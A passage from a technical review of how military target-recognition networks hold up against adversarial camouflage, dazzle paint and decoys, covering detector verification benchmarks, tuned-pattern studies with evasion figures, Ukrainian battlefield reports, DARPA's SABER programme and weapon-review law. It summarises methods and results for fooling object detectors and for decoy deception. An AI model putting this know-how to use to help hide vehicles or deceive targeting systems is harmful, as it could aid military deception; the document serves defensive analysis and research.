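Verifiers can also certify a detector against small changes to every pixel, as they do for classifiers. The 2026 verification competition included three benchmarks of this general kind. Ladner and colleagues describe one in detail, which uses a reduced version of the YOLOv2 detector on colour images of 52 by 52 pixels. The network divides each image into a 13-by-13 grid and predicts five boxes per cell, or 845 in all.

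The verifier must prove that, for every allowed change to the image, at least one box still predicts the original object with confidence above a set threshold. The simplest way is to find one box that does so under every change. If no single box does, the property may still hold, because different boxes may detect the object under different changes. The verifier then has to track several boxes together, which is harder than bounding each one separately. As with ObjectSeeker, extra false boxes do not violate the property.

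α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 cases, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT proved 64 each, and PyRAT proved 50. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes linear bounds without branch-and-bound, proved eight, so most of the cases are not trivial. No tool found a counterexample. These are strong results for a very small detector, with input images so small that a vehicle filling a third of the width is only about 17 pixels long.

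The organisers had not received descriptions of the other two benchmarks when they published their report, so those results are harder to interpret. CCTSDB-YOLO has 39 cases and two networks of about 100,000 parameters. Four tools solved every case, proving 11 and finding counterexamples for 28. Only two input numbers vary in each case, compared with thousands in an ordinary norm ball, which makes an exhaustive search far easier.

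The benchmark from the aerospace company Collins uses a network closer to a practical size, with 1.8 million parameters and about 1.2 million inputs, roughly the number of values in a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels. Four tools found counterexamples in all six cases. These counterexamples reveal faults in the network but do not show that any tool can prove a property of a detector this large.

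## Camouflage and adversarial paint

Certified patch defences rely on the part of a vehicle that the patch leaves unchanged, but paint can change nearly the whole visible surface. The paint's effect on a network depends on the kind of pattern.

Ordinary camouflage imitates the background. It lowers the contrast between a vehicle and the ground and breaks up its outline, which makes the vehicle harder for people and networks to find.

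Disruptive paint, or dazzle, is a highly visible scheme that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for warships in 1917. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, explains that its blocks of contrasting colour made it harder to judge a ship's course and speed through a periscope. Against a network, the aim is to make a vehicle look unlike the images in the training set, which doesn't require the painter to know anything about the network.

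Adversarial camouflage is a pattern tuned by an algorithm to make a network miss or mislabel an object from many angles. The tuning usually requires full access to a network, though not necessarily the one being attacked. The result may look garish or pass for a standard military pattern.

### Tests in simulation

Camouflage wraps around the object, so it has to work from every side, whereas a flat patch works only from some directions. Researchers therefore put the pattern on a 3D model and render it in many scenes, varying the camera angle and distance, the lighting and the weather. They run a detector on each image and compare the results with those for the same object in its normal colours.

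Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, did this with an Audi in the driving simulator CARLA. They viewed the car from eight elevation angles between 0° and 60°, circling it in 2° steps, for 1,440 views at each distance. They tuned the pattern against YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, and then tested it on five other detectors. The table gives average precision for the car at an IoU of 0.5. RAUCA is the strongest earlier pattern in the comparison.

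| Test | Normal paint | RAUCA | New pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, all angles at 10 m | 90.17% | 13.19% | 2.16% |
| YOLOv3, five distances from 5 to 15 m | 82.33% | 15.99% | 2.53% |
| YOLOv3, noon, sunset, night, fog and rain | 89.56% | 22.24% | 2.86% |
| DETR | 97.56% | 13.53% | 6.28% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.68% | 23.34% | 14.57% |
| YOLOX | 95.30% | 30.80% | 22.65% |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.71% | 33.77% | 28.11% |
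| PVT | 90.36% | 35.43% | 28.25% |

The pattern almost eliminated detection by the network it was tuned on and greatly reduced detection by the others. It was least effective at ground level, where YOLOv3 still reached 12.53%. Liang and colleagues attribute this to unpatterned parts of the car, such as the tyres.

These tests provide little evidence about a drone searching from far away. The greatest distance tested was 15 m, and the car would take up far fewer pixels at several hundred metres. Liang and colleagues note that the pattern loses detail with distance, which can weaken its effect. The detectors were also trained on everyday photographs, so they performed poorly on steep views even without an attack. At 60° above the horizontal, YOLOv3's average precision on the car in normal paint was only 45.30%.

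In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied patterned clothing worn by people seen from drones. They tuned one pattern against Faster R-CNN and another against YOLOv8, then measured how often eight detectors missed the wearer. They counted a miss when no "person" box with confidence above 0.5 overlapped the wearer with an IoU of at least 0.1.

| Detector | VFACamou, tuned on Faster R-CNN | VFACamou, tuned on YOLOv8 | UV-Attack, tuned on YOLOv8 |
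|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 95.60% | 78.72% | 72.02% |
| FCOS | 95.60% | 68.46% | 70.06% |
| Faster R-CNN | 93.02% | 53.74% | 52.00% |
| RetinaNet | 89.72% | 57.96% | 62.14% |
| SSD | 78.40% | 57.14% | 60.86% |
| YOLOv8 | 66.10% | 66.86% | 58.36% |
| YOLOv9 | 56.34% | 13.64% | 21.90% |
| YOLOv3 | 40.32% | 24.56% | 35.88% |

Among the patterns tuned on YOLOv8, UV-Attack did better than Yan and colleagues' method on five of the eight detectors, although they write that their method consistently outperforms the others. They also didn't include ordinary clothes in the comparison. SSD missed 25% to 37% of people wearing three older patterns, two of which hardly affected Faster R-CNN, so SSD may miss many people even without an attack. Training simulated views from only 2° to 18° above the horizontal, so it didn't cover a drone looking steeply down.

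*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) has the most informative control, because it compares each tuned pattern with random ones in the same colours and style. A team from Fraunhofer IOSB and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany presented it at a military communications conference in May 2026. Their patterns use only the colours and angular shapes of existing military camouflage. The detector was a version of YOLOv10, and the measure was average precision over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The ranges cover five sets of colours.

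| Where the pattern appears | Random patterns | Tuned patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted onto people in photographs | 45% | 39–42% |
| Covering the clothes of computer-generated people | 59–70% | 26–29% |
| The same people in front of other backgrounds | 86–89% | 38–51% |

The random patterns were equally unfamiliar to the detector, yet it found most people wearing them against the new backgrounds. The tuned arrangement of shapes, rather than the unusual clothing, therefore caused most of the drop in detection. Liang and colleagues' results support this conclusion. DAS, one of the older tuned patterns they tested, covered the car in an unusual design but lowered YOLOv3's average precision only from 90.17% to 86.81%.

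The Fraunhofer patterns also worked on other detectors, cutting average precision by 18 to 51 percentage points, with a mean of 37, across several sizes of YOLO versions 9 to 12. But switching a tuned pattern to a different set of colours largely removed the effect, so printing errors, fading or coloured light might make a real garment less effective. The team left colour calibration and physical tests for later and says it does not claim physical stealth.

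### Printed patterns and scale models

Liang and colleagues printed their pattern onto 1:24 scale models of the car and photographed them from all sides, at three elevation angles and three distances. The pattern worked less well than in simulation, especially from low angles. Detection fell as the camera moved away, but they think this was probably because the detector does worse at longer range.

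A scale model tests the printing and the shape of the surface, but it cannot reproduce a view through hundreds of metres of air. A model photographed from 1 m fills as much of the frame as the full-size car does at 24 m. The test also leaves out dust, wear and vibration.

Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *R-PGA* that earlier work relied on simulators such as CARLA, whose images differ from real ones, and tuned patterns for the best average result, which can fail badly in particular views or light. They reconstructed real scenes from photographs, using Gaussian splats with adjustable lighting, and tested patterns over camera pitch, direction, distance and illumination. Compared with the best competing pattern, theirs lowered average precision at an IoU of 0.5 by a further 6.56% in digital tests and 6.12% in physical ones. These figures compare one attack with another, so they do not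 show how often a detector still finds the vehicle.

The point about averages also matters to a defender because a drone films a vehicle from a series of positions, and a pattern that works from 95% of directions may still fail in some frames. Whether those failures are enough for the system to report a target depends on how many frames it needs, which none of the average-precision figures takes into account.

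Among these studies, the closest to a full-size aerial test used clothing. Yan and colleagues printed the pattern tuned on Faster R-CNN onto a shirt and trousers, then used a drone to film a person wearing them outdoors in different poses and at different distances. They describe the physical performance as strong and stable. But a test with one walking person is weak evidence about vehicles, which are larger and rigid, and which an operator may search for with a thermal camera.

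According to the Fraunhofer paper, Zhu and others made clothing with patterns that fooled thermal detectors even when the wearers were moving. Such patterns have to change how hot a surface appears, so results from tests of coloured paint do not carry over to thermal images.

### Why the existing certificates do not apply

Suppose a dark truck fills a tenth of a 224-by-224 colour image, about 15,050 values, and white stripes raise half of these by 0.6. The L∞ distance is then 0.6, 19 times the usual radius of 8/255. The L2 distance is 0.6 × √7,526, or about 52, while typical smoothing certificates reach about 1.

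Ordinary camouflage, like thick fog, causes the opposite problem. If a truck's paint matches the ground to within eight camera levels at every pixel, the usual L∞ ball around the image also contains the same scene without the truck.

Geometric and semantic certificates cover changes that a few numbers can describe, but paint can have a different colour at every point on the hull. A proof about fog or rotation also starts from a photograph of the vehicle in one paint scheme, so the tester has to recompute the proof after the vehicle is repainted.

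Masking fails because any mask that covers the paint also covers the vehicle. A masking defence could still certify such an image, but only if the network gave the right label with the vehicle hidden. Shaya's radar network often did this by using the surrounding ground. Here a certificate would be evidence of a fault, because the network would label the same patch of ground "tank" even with no tank there.

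### What a certificate for surface colour would need

Let T be the list of colours on a vehicle's surface, φ the camera's position, and I(T, φ) the resulting image. The obvious certificate would prove that a detector finds the vehicle for every T in an allowed set 𝒯 and every camera position in a range.

If 𝒯 contains every possible paint job, no accurate detector can have this certificate. For any single camera position, one of those paint jobs reproduces the ground behind the vehicle. The image is then identical to a picture of the empty scene, apart from shadows and glare, so an accurate detector should report no vehicle.

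Several views together are more promising, because the same paint has to work in all of them. Suppose a matt armour plate appears against pale snow of value 0.7 from one side and dark forest of value 0.3 from the other. The paint can match either background, so neither view alone guarantees detection. But any paint differs from at least one of the backgrounds by 0.2 or more, so a detector that needs a contrast of 0.15 will always find the plate in at least one view.

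A useful certificate would have the same form. Let s be the detector's confidence that the vehicle is present, τ the threshold for reporting it, and Φ the set of camera positions along a flight path. The statement to prove is

$$\max_{\varphi \in \Phi}\, s\big(I(T,\varphi)\big) > \tau \quad \text{for all } T \in \mathcal{T}.$$

A certificate against camouflage would prove that no allowed paint job can hide the vehicle along the whole path. The proof would need a 3D model of the vehicle and its surroundings, limits on the colours and gloss that real paint can have, and a verifier that accounts for every view showing the same paint.

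The rendering step is manageable when the camera positions are fixed. In the formula for Gaussian splats given earlier, a pixel's colour is a weighted sum of the blobs' colours. Linear bounds describe such a sum exactly, so a verifier could pass ranges of colour through the renderer without losing precision. Ji and colleagues instead fix the colours and bound the effect of moving the camera. If both the colours and the camera positions vary, the verifier has to bound products of colours and weights, which is harder.

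The recognition network is the bigger obstacle. Treated as a box, a vehicle 7 m long, 3 m wide and 2.5 m high has a visible surface of about 71 square metres. Dividing this into 10 cm squares gives 7,100 squares and 21,300 colour values. An ordinary norm ball on a 224-pixel image has seven times as many values, but each can change by only about 0.03, while a paint value can cover most of the range from 0 to 1. The interval method for patches worked poorly with such wide ranges even on a small part of a small image.

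None of the methods described so far provides this certificate, and there appears to be no published one that does. Proofs about less drastic changes of colour are within reach, however. A layer of dust moves each pixel of the vehicle from its original value x towards the colour of the dust, d:

$$x' = (1-k)\,x + k\,d.$$

Dust on a vehicle follows the fog formula, applied only to the vehicle's pixels, with k as the share of the surface that the dust hides. If the clean pixel value x is 0.2, the dust value d is 0.5 and k is 0.5, the pixel becomes 0.35, far outside the usual L∞ ball. Uneven dust would need a separate k for each marked panel, like the separate temperatures in a thermal image.

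A tester can also render a fixed list of known paint schemes and run the network on all of them. With 20 schemes and the 1,440 views that Liang and colleagues used, this takes 28,800 runs. It establishes how the network behaves on those exact images, but not at the angles between them or on a new scheme that an opponent invents.

### Adversarial training as an alternative without proof

A developer can instead train the detector on attacked images. PBCAT, a method presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, adds small adversarial patches to the training images, along with faint changes across the whole image. The combination is meant to protect against attacks not used in training, including patterns that cover a whole surface. Against one recent attack of that kind, PBCAT reports detection accuracy 29.7% higher than with earlier defences.

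That large gain supports the idea that a detector can learn some resistance to camouflage without seeing every pattern. It does not establish a lower bound on performance, because an opponent with access to the retrained detector could tune a new pattern against it, and the method does not limit how well that pattern would work. SAC's results vary across families of patches, which shows that a single test can be misleading.

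The Fraunhofer team suggest using their patterns to test detectors for weaknesses and to add to their training data. Because each pattern loses most of its effect in other colours, a developer should check whether a detector trained on patterns in one set of colours also resists patterns tuned for another.

### Zebra-striped trucks in Ukraine

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks painted in bold black and white began appearing on social media. Newdick describes two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one with roughly straight stripes and one with leaf-like swirls. Ukraine was then expanding its drone strikes on Russian supply routes far behind the front, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026).

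Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin thinks the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images the network trained on. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy gives a similar explanation. Russian vehicles often share the same camouflage and markings, so a network may learn to rely on these to identify them.

This is plausible but untested. The random patterns in the Fraunhofer study were also unfamiliar, and detectors still performed fairly well against them. But those detectors were trained on photographs of people in all sorts of clothes, and a military network trained only on green trucks could be much more fragile. The reports don't indicate that anyone tuned the stripes against a particular network, so the results for adversarial camouflage do not show how well the stripes work.

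The nearest precedent is also anecdotal. In 2023, Russia began laying car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Newdick quotes Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, who said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. Moore gave this as an example in a discussion of AI models and data, and gave no detection rates.

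Any advantage would probably be short-lived. In Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Humphreys expects any one paint job to have "a brief shelf life". Ukrainian developers could retrain a network on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and Russian crews could then change the pattern and restart the cycle. Chapple reported in *Zebra Trucks* that AI experts expect the same of any vivid pattern. Nobody has estimated how long a cycle would last. Newdick notes that developers can train networks quickly on artificial images, but that it is unclear how they would cope with an endless supply of new patterns.

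Newdick also suggests that drones could be trained to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them and any vehicle that has them could be presumed hostile. But anyone could fool a network that treats stripes as proof of a target by painting them on a civilian lorry or a wooden frame.

No public measurement shows whether the paint works. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said it would not prevent strikes in any way, as reported in UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). Kolesnyk has direct experience but an obvious interest in saying so, and he gave no figures. Strikes on striped trucks would not show whether the paint works, because a human pilot can easily see the stripes. A spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence technology platform, said a human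 always authorises drone strikes. Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) also describes battlefield drones as still controlled by remote operators.

The paint could still matter at an earlier stage, when software searches a long stretch of road and suggests targets to an operator. To measure that effect, a tester would need to film painted and unpainted trucks on similar roads and run the same detector on both. Reliably distinguishing a 90% detection rate from an 80% one takes about 200 independent sightings of each kind of truck. The result would apply only to that detector and that type of camera. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, lists sensor quality, the sophistication of the algorithm and the use of thermal cameras among the factors that matter.

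### DARPA's SABER programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has a programme intended to produce such measurements. DARPA writes in *SABER* that attacks on AI, including adversarial patches, data poisoning and model theft, "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". Researchers usually test them in simulation or in physical settings far more controlled than a battlefield, so DARPA considers the risks to military AI largely unknown. The zebra stripes do not contradict this, because nobody has published a measurement of their effect.

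SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, for autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme of repeated exercises in battlefield conditions. According to AFCEA, a military communications association, the first four months are for planning, followed by a nine-month exercise that includes tests on unmanned ground vehicles.

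The plans address some of the gaps in the academic studies. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will receive different amounts of information about the systems, to find out how much an attacker's access matters. The team must also consider several sensors at once. The ground vehicle has colour cameras and lidar, which measures shape with laser pulses, and the aircraft has colour and thermal cameras. A pattern that fools a colour camera leaves a vehicle's shape unchanged, so it may achieve little against a system that combines the camera with lidar.

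In May 2026, the software company Kitware announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract (Kitware, 2026). It is leading development of physical attack techniques and will take part in field tests. BAE Systems has a $3.9 million contract, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. Neither announcement includes test results. If the planned schedule started with Kitware's contract, the first exercise would end around June 2027.

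## Decoys: when a stable answer is the wrong one

A decoy is an object built or placed so that an opponent mistakes it for a target. Camouflage and patches change a network's answer to a real vehicle, and they fall outside a certificate's guarantee by altering the image more than its perturbation set allows. A decoy doesn't have to alter the image. If an inflatable tank is convincing, the network labels an ordinary picture of it "tank", and a certificate for that picture proves that this wrong label is stable.

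### The label at the centre of the set

A certificate guarantees that the network gives every image in the perturbation set the same label as the image at its centre, whether or not that label is correct. In a test set, a person who knew what was in front of the camera supplied the correct label, but nobody in the field has that knowledge. If the network labels an unaltered image of a decoy "tank", that label is already wrong, and the certificate only shows that the neighbouring images get the same wrong label.

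Certifying against a larger perturbation set would not help. A full-size inflatable tank still looks like a tank from a slightly different angle, in light fog or with a poster on its side, so geometric, semantic and patch certificates can all hold for the wrong label, "tank". Spoofed certificates also apply to wrong labels, but they require an altered image that a person would still label correctly, whereas a good decoy fools the person too.

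A decoy may have a larger certified radius than a real target. Suppose a smoothed network with σ = 0.5 assigns the label "tank" to 99% of the noisy copies of an image of an inflatable decoy in an open field, but to only 90% of those of a real tank under netting. The certified radii are 1.16 and 0.64, so an operator who ranked targets by radius would put the decoy first. Armies do place decoys this way. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* describes a dummy launcher that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found in December 2026. According to the brigade, Russian troops leave such dummies in view and hide working weapons nearby.

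What an operator wants to know is how likely it is that the object is real, given the image x. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid x)}{P(\text{decoy} \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{decoy})} \times \frac{P(x \mid \text{real})}{P(x \mid \text{decoy})}.$$

The first factor on the right is the ratio of real tanks to decoys in the area. The second, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more often a real tank produces such an image than a decoy does. If the likelihood ratio is 2 and there are 60 real tanks for every 40 decoys, the odds that the object is a real tank are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If the opponent sets out nine decoys for each tank, the odds fall to 2 to 9, or about 18%, even though the image, the label and the certificate are the same.

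### Four hard cases

When two different objects produce identical images, a network has to give both the same answer. If the correct answers differ, the network is wrong about at least one object, and making it more accurate or robust can't fix this because the images contain nothing that distinguishes the two. Whether an image contains enough information to tell two objects apart depends on the case.

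If a decoy matches a tank in shape and colour and differs only in heat or radar return, a colour photograph does not show the difference. A thermal image shows it if the tank's engine has run recently and the decoy has no heater, but may not show it after a cold night.

The label "tank" is correct for a destroyed tank, but the operator needs to know whether the tank still works. An image may show scorch marks, a missing track or a hole in the hull. If the damage is on the far side, a second view would reveal it. If fire has gutted the inside but left the hull intact, photographs from outside may not be enough. Defense Express also reports that Russian troops disguised a damaged tank as the one that had been firing, while the working tank stood in a better-hidden shelter nearby.

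A civilian truck of a military type is even harder to classify. The Russian army uses Ural and KAMAZ trucks, but both companies also sell to civilian customers. A photograph can show the model and perhaps some markings, but anyone can paint markings. Whether the truck is military depends on who is using it and for what, which a picture of the truck alone does not show, and radar and thermal cameras would not show it either.

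In the last case, a crew disguises a real tank as a truck by building a canvas and wood shell around it. If the tracks show below the canvas, a better network might find the tank. If the shell hides everything, the photograph shows only what looks like a truck, and a certificate proves that the label "truck" is stable. The error is now a missed target instead of a false one. Radar might still detect the steel turret through the canvas.

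Low resolution can also hide signs of a decoy. If a vehicle 7 m long spans 100 pixels, each pixel covers 7 cm, so a 2 cm seam on an inflatable hull is less than a third of a pixel wide. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, notes that both sides in Ukraine rely on cheap drones with low-resolution video, which lowers the detail a decoy needs.

Sometimes the image holds the information needed to tell a tank from a decoy, but a certificate prevents the network from using it. Suppose the pictures of a tank and of its decoy differ by at most 0.05 in any pixel value. The image halfway between them is within 0.025 of each, so it lies inside the L∞ balls of radius 8/255 (about 0.031) around both pictures. A network with certificates at that radius for both pictures must therefore give them the same label. This is the excessive invariance described earlier, at the radius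 researchers commonly use.

### Training on decoys

A developer can photograph known decoys and train the network to give them their own label. A certificate for a correctly labelled decoy image then has some value, because it proves that small changes to the image will not make the network label it a "tank". But the proof covers only images close to that one, so it does not extend to a new decoy design.

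Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, suggests that a system trained on confirmed examples may recognise a known fake, but that a new one may fool the system the first time it appears. Maurin presents neither as a demonstrated result. New designs are cheap. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) reports that some inflatable aircraft cost a few hundred dollars and that Chinese manufacturers make decoys to order.

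Training can also create a new weakness. If a network learns that visible seams mean "decoy", a tank crew can paint seams on a real hull to make the network classify the tank as a decoy.

### Adding sensors

A second sensor can provide information the first lacks. If their readings are independent given the type of object, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose there are nine decoys for each tank and the colour image cannot tell them apart, so its ratio is 1. A thermal reading with a ratio of 5 and a radar reading with a ratio of 4 raise the odds that the object is a tank from 1:9 to 20:9, which raises the probability from 10% to 69%. If the decoy has a heater and a radar reflector good enough to bring both ratios down to 1, the probability stays at 10%.

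According to Militarnyi, the Chinese company Gauss already advertises inflatables that imitate the heat and radio emissions of real equipment, and inflatable hangars whose thermal signature suggests there is something inside. TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* describes a US Army exercise in which a unit lured its opponents into attacking and revealing their positions by pairing inflatable guns with transmitters that sent false signals.

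Adding sensors is still the best response to decoys, because each sensor forces the opponent to copy another physical property, and some are hard to copy. An inflatable tank, for example, cannot easily drive across a field and leave tracks. The benefit depends on how hard these properties are to copy, which has to be measured. A certificate for a network that combines several sensors would prove only that its answer is stable under small changes in all the readings, which is the same limited guarantee as for one sensor.

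### Rejecting unfamiliar images

A system could also use out-of-distribution detection, which scores how closely each image resembles the training data and refuses to label those below a threshold. This may work against a crude decoy, but a good decoy is designed to produce images like those in the training data.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, set out when such detection is possible in principle:

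- If familiar and unfamiliar objects can produce the same images, perfect detection is impossible. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) also proves impossibility results for overlapping distributions.
- If they never produce the same image but can come arbitrarily close, no method can learn the boundary in every case, because a finite training set does not show where the familiar images end.
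- If they are always more than some known distance τ apart, detection is learnable. A detector can accept every image within τ of a training image and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar image, and it rejects fewer and fewer familiar ones as the training set grows.

A decoy maker tries to reduce τ to zero. When τ is zero, decoys and tanks produce the same images with the same frequencies, so a detector that wrongly rejects 5% of real tanks also rejects 5% of decoys.

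Even decoys that resemble only some real vehicles limit how many a detector can catch. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) proves such a limit for systems that adapt to new conditions without labels. Suppose a system may raise false alarms on at most 10% of real vehicles, and 1,000 images arrive. In one case, 50 images show decoys that resemble the strangest tenth of real vehicles. The other 950 include 95 real vehicles from that tenth, making 145 strange images. In the other case, all 1,000 vehicles are real, and mud has made strange-looking ones more common. The images are the same in both cases, so the system must stay within 100 alarms in both. It can therefore catch at most 100/145, or 69%, of the decoys.

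In Balachandran's tests on image, text and document data, unadjusted detectors set for a 10% false-alarm rate on their training data had an actual rate of 19.4%. Balachandran's method needs no labels and provably keeps false alarms within the limit with high probability. It retained a median of 67% of the detections that an ideally adjusted detector would make, close to the theoretical ceiling.

Detectors that reward consistent scores would also favour decoys. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) describes a detector that scores many noisy copies of an image and takes the median. If the median is high enough, the detector adds a bonus that grows as the scores become more consistent, on the theory that networks behave erratically on unfamiliar images. This makes it much harder to fool with small pixel changes, but a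 convincing inflatable tank would probably get high, consistent scores and so receive the bonus. The method has no certificate, and it was tested on everyday image collections, not decoys. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the median score alone also accepted 61.67% of images from CIFAR-100, whose classes are different. A decoy resembles its original far more closely than CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10.

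### Certified out-of-distribution detection

Some detectors come with proofs. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) presented an early method that guarantees low confidence on images far from the training data, but a good decoy is not far from that data. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) extended worst-case guarantees to images from related classification tasks.

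ProoD, which Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, introduced, adds a small second network that estimates the probability q(x) that an image is familiar. If q is low, the system moves its answer towards an equal probability for each of the K classes. For any image x, its confidence in a class therefore satisfies

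$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{confidence}(x') \;\le\; \frac{K-1}{K}\,\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} q(x') + \frac{1}{K}.$$

Interval bounds give the upper limit on q. With nine classes and a limit of 0.2, no image in the ball can have a confidence above 29%. With a limit of 0.95, the bound on confidence is 96%, which guarantees almost nothing.

Meinke and colleagues tested ProoD on a network that classifies nine types of animal with 97.25% accuracy. The table shows the chance that a random animal picture gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar picture. Guessing would give 50%. In the last column, an adversary may change each value of the unfamiliar picture by up to 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255.

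| Unfamiliar pictures | Unaltered | Guaranteed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 96.9% | 57.5% |
| Aircraft | 99.8% | 67.4% |
| Cars | 99.9% | 65.7% |

The guarantee is valid but weak, even for telling animals from aircraft. A deployed system also needs a fixed threshold, and Meinke and colleagues report that no method at the time could usefully bound how many unfamiliar images would pass it under attack. ProoD also needs suitable unfamiliar images for training.

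Better bounds would not solve the decoy problem. ProoD can prove that an image with a low familiarity score q will still have a low score after a small change, but that doesn't help if the second network already gives the inflatable tank a q of 0.95.

### Decoys in the war in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both use decoys heavily. Militarnyi quotes Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that the role of decoys has grown because constant drone reconnaissance makes large equipment hard to hide.

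Russia's spending on decoys is uncertain. Brüggmann (2026), in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, reports that Russia imported about €110 million worth of aircraft, tanks and other equipment, mostly from China, under a customs code that points to plastic sheeting instead of steel. Militarnyi, drawing on reporting by *The Telegraph*, gives a figure of at least 10 billion roubles and warns that the code also covers sports and tourism goods. The total therefore doesn't show how much Russia spent on decoys. According to Russian media, Russia spent at least 48 million roubles on inflatable decoys in 2021, which is a firmer but much older figure.

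Cheaper decoys are common too. Ukrainian crews build them from wood, metal and parts of broken equipment. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (November 2026) reported fake air-defence positions along roads in occupied territory.

The best figures on decoys concern drones. Maurin describes unarmed Russian drones, made of foam or wood, that carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly. On radar they resemble armed Shahed drones closely enough that defenders treat them as threats. According to media reports that Maurin cites, these decoys made up half of the swarms launched at Ukraine. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones that cost about $2,500 each.

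### Deceiving people and deceiving software

Most of these reports are about deceiving people. The dummy launcher and the dressed-up tank, for example, were meant to mislead drone operators. Talanov, a designer of inflatable decoys cited by UNITED24 Media, says a decoy is useful even when an operator suspects it, because doubt slows the decision. The Modern War Institute notes that by the time someone identifies a decoy, it has served its purpose, since the real unit has had time to fire or move.

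In January 2025, while serving in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, Maurin made a fake radio call, pretending to be in a trench that Russian troops might have taken. Within two minutes, two soldiers came out to check, apparently with a prisoner, which showed who held the trench. This was a human reaction, and Maurin writes that the effect on automated classifiers "is my proposal, not an observed result". Maurin founded a company that develops decoys, and so has an interest in the proposal. The drone decoys show that false radar signatures can use up interceptors, but the published figures do not separate mistakes by software from decisions by crews.

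Three other pieces on deceiving machines describe intentions, but none gives a rate at which recognition software mistook a decoy for a target. Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that the Chinese army trains troops to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that AI misidentifies them. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) urges small US units to turn the enemy's identification tools into a weakness. A legal analysis in Opinio Juris (2026) discusses machine-to-machine deception and notes that military deception is lawful within generally narrow limits.

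A tester could measure such a rate without much difficulty by filming a decoy and the real vehicle from the same positions and counting how often the network labels each one "tank". If the network gives that label to 95% of the real vehicle's pictures and 90% of the decoy's, the likelihood ratio is 1.06, and the label gives an operator almost no help in telling them apart. If it gives the label to only 10% of the decoy's pictures, the ratio is 9.5, at least until the opponent changes the decoy's design.

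## From a certificate to a claim about a weapon

A certificate describes what a network outputs for a stated set of images. The people who approve a weapon have to judge how it will behave when an opponent is trying to defeat it and civilians may be nearby. Using a certificate to support that judgment requires several assumptions, which people tend to overlook when a network is called "certified".

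### What a weapon review has to establish

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to review new weapons and determine whether using them would break international law in some or all circumstances. For target recognition, the central rule is distinction, under which armed forces may attack only military objectives. The protocol prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, and it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian.

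The protocol sets no maximum error rate. A reviewer therefore has to find out how often a network will label a civilian lorry as a military one where the weapon will operate, and judge whether that rate is acceptable. Predictability also matters, and since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

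The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own rules. Its main policy on autonomy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The directive requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in "realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It also requires AI in weapons to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing, and its definition of failure includes those caused by decoys. Russian crews already use paint and decoys, so both are practicable countermeasures.

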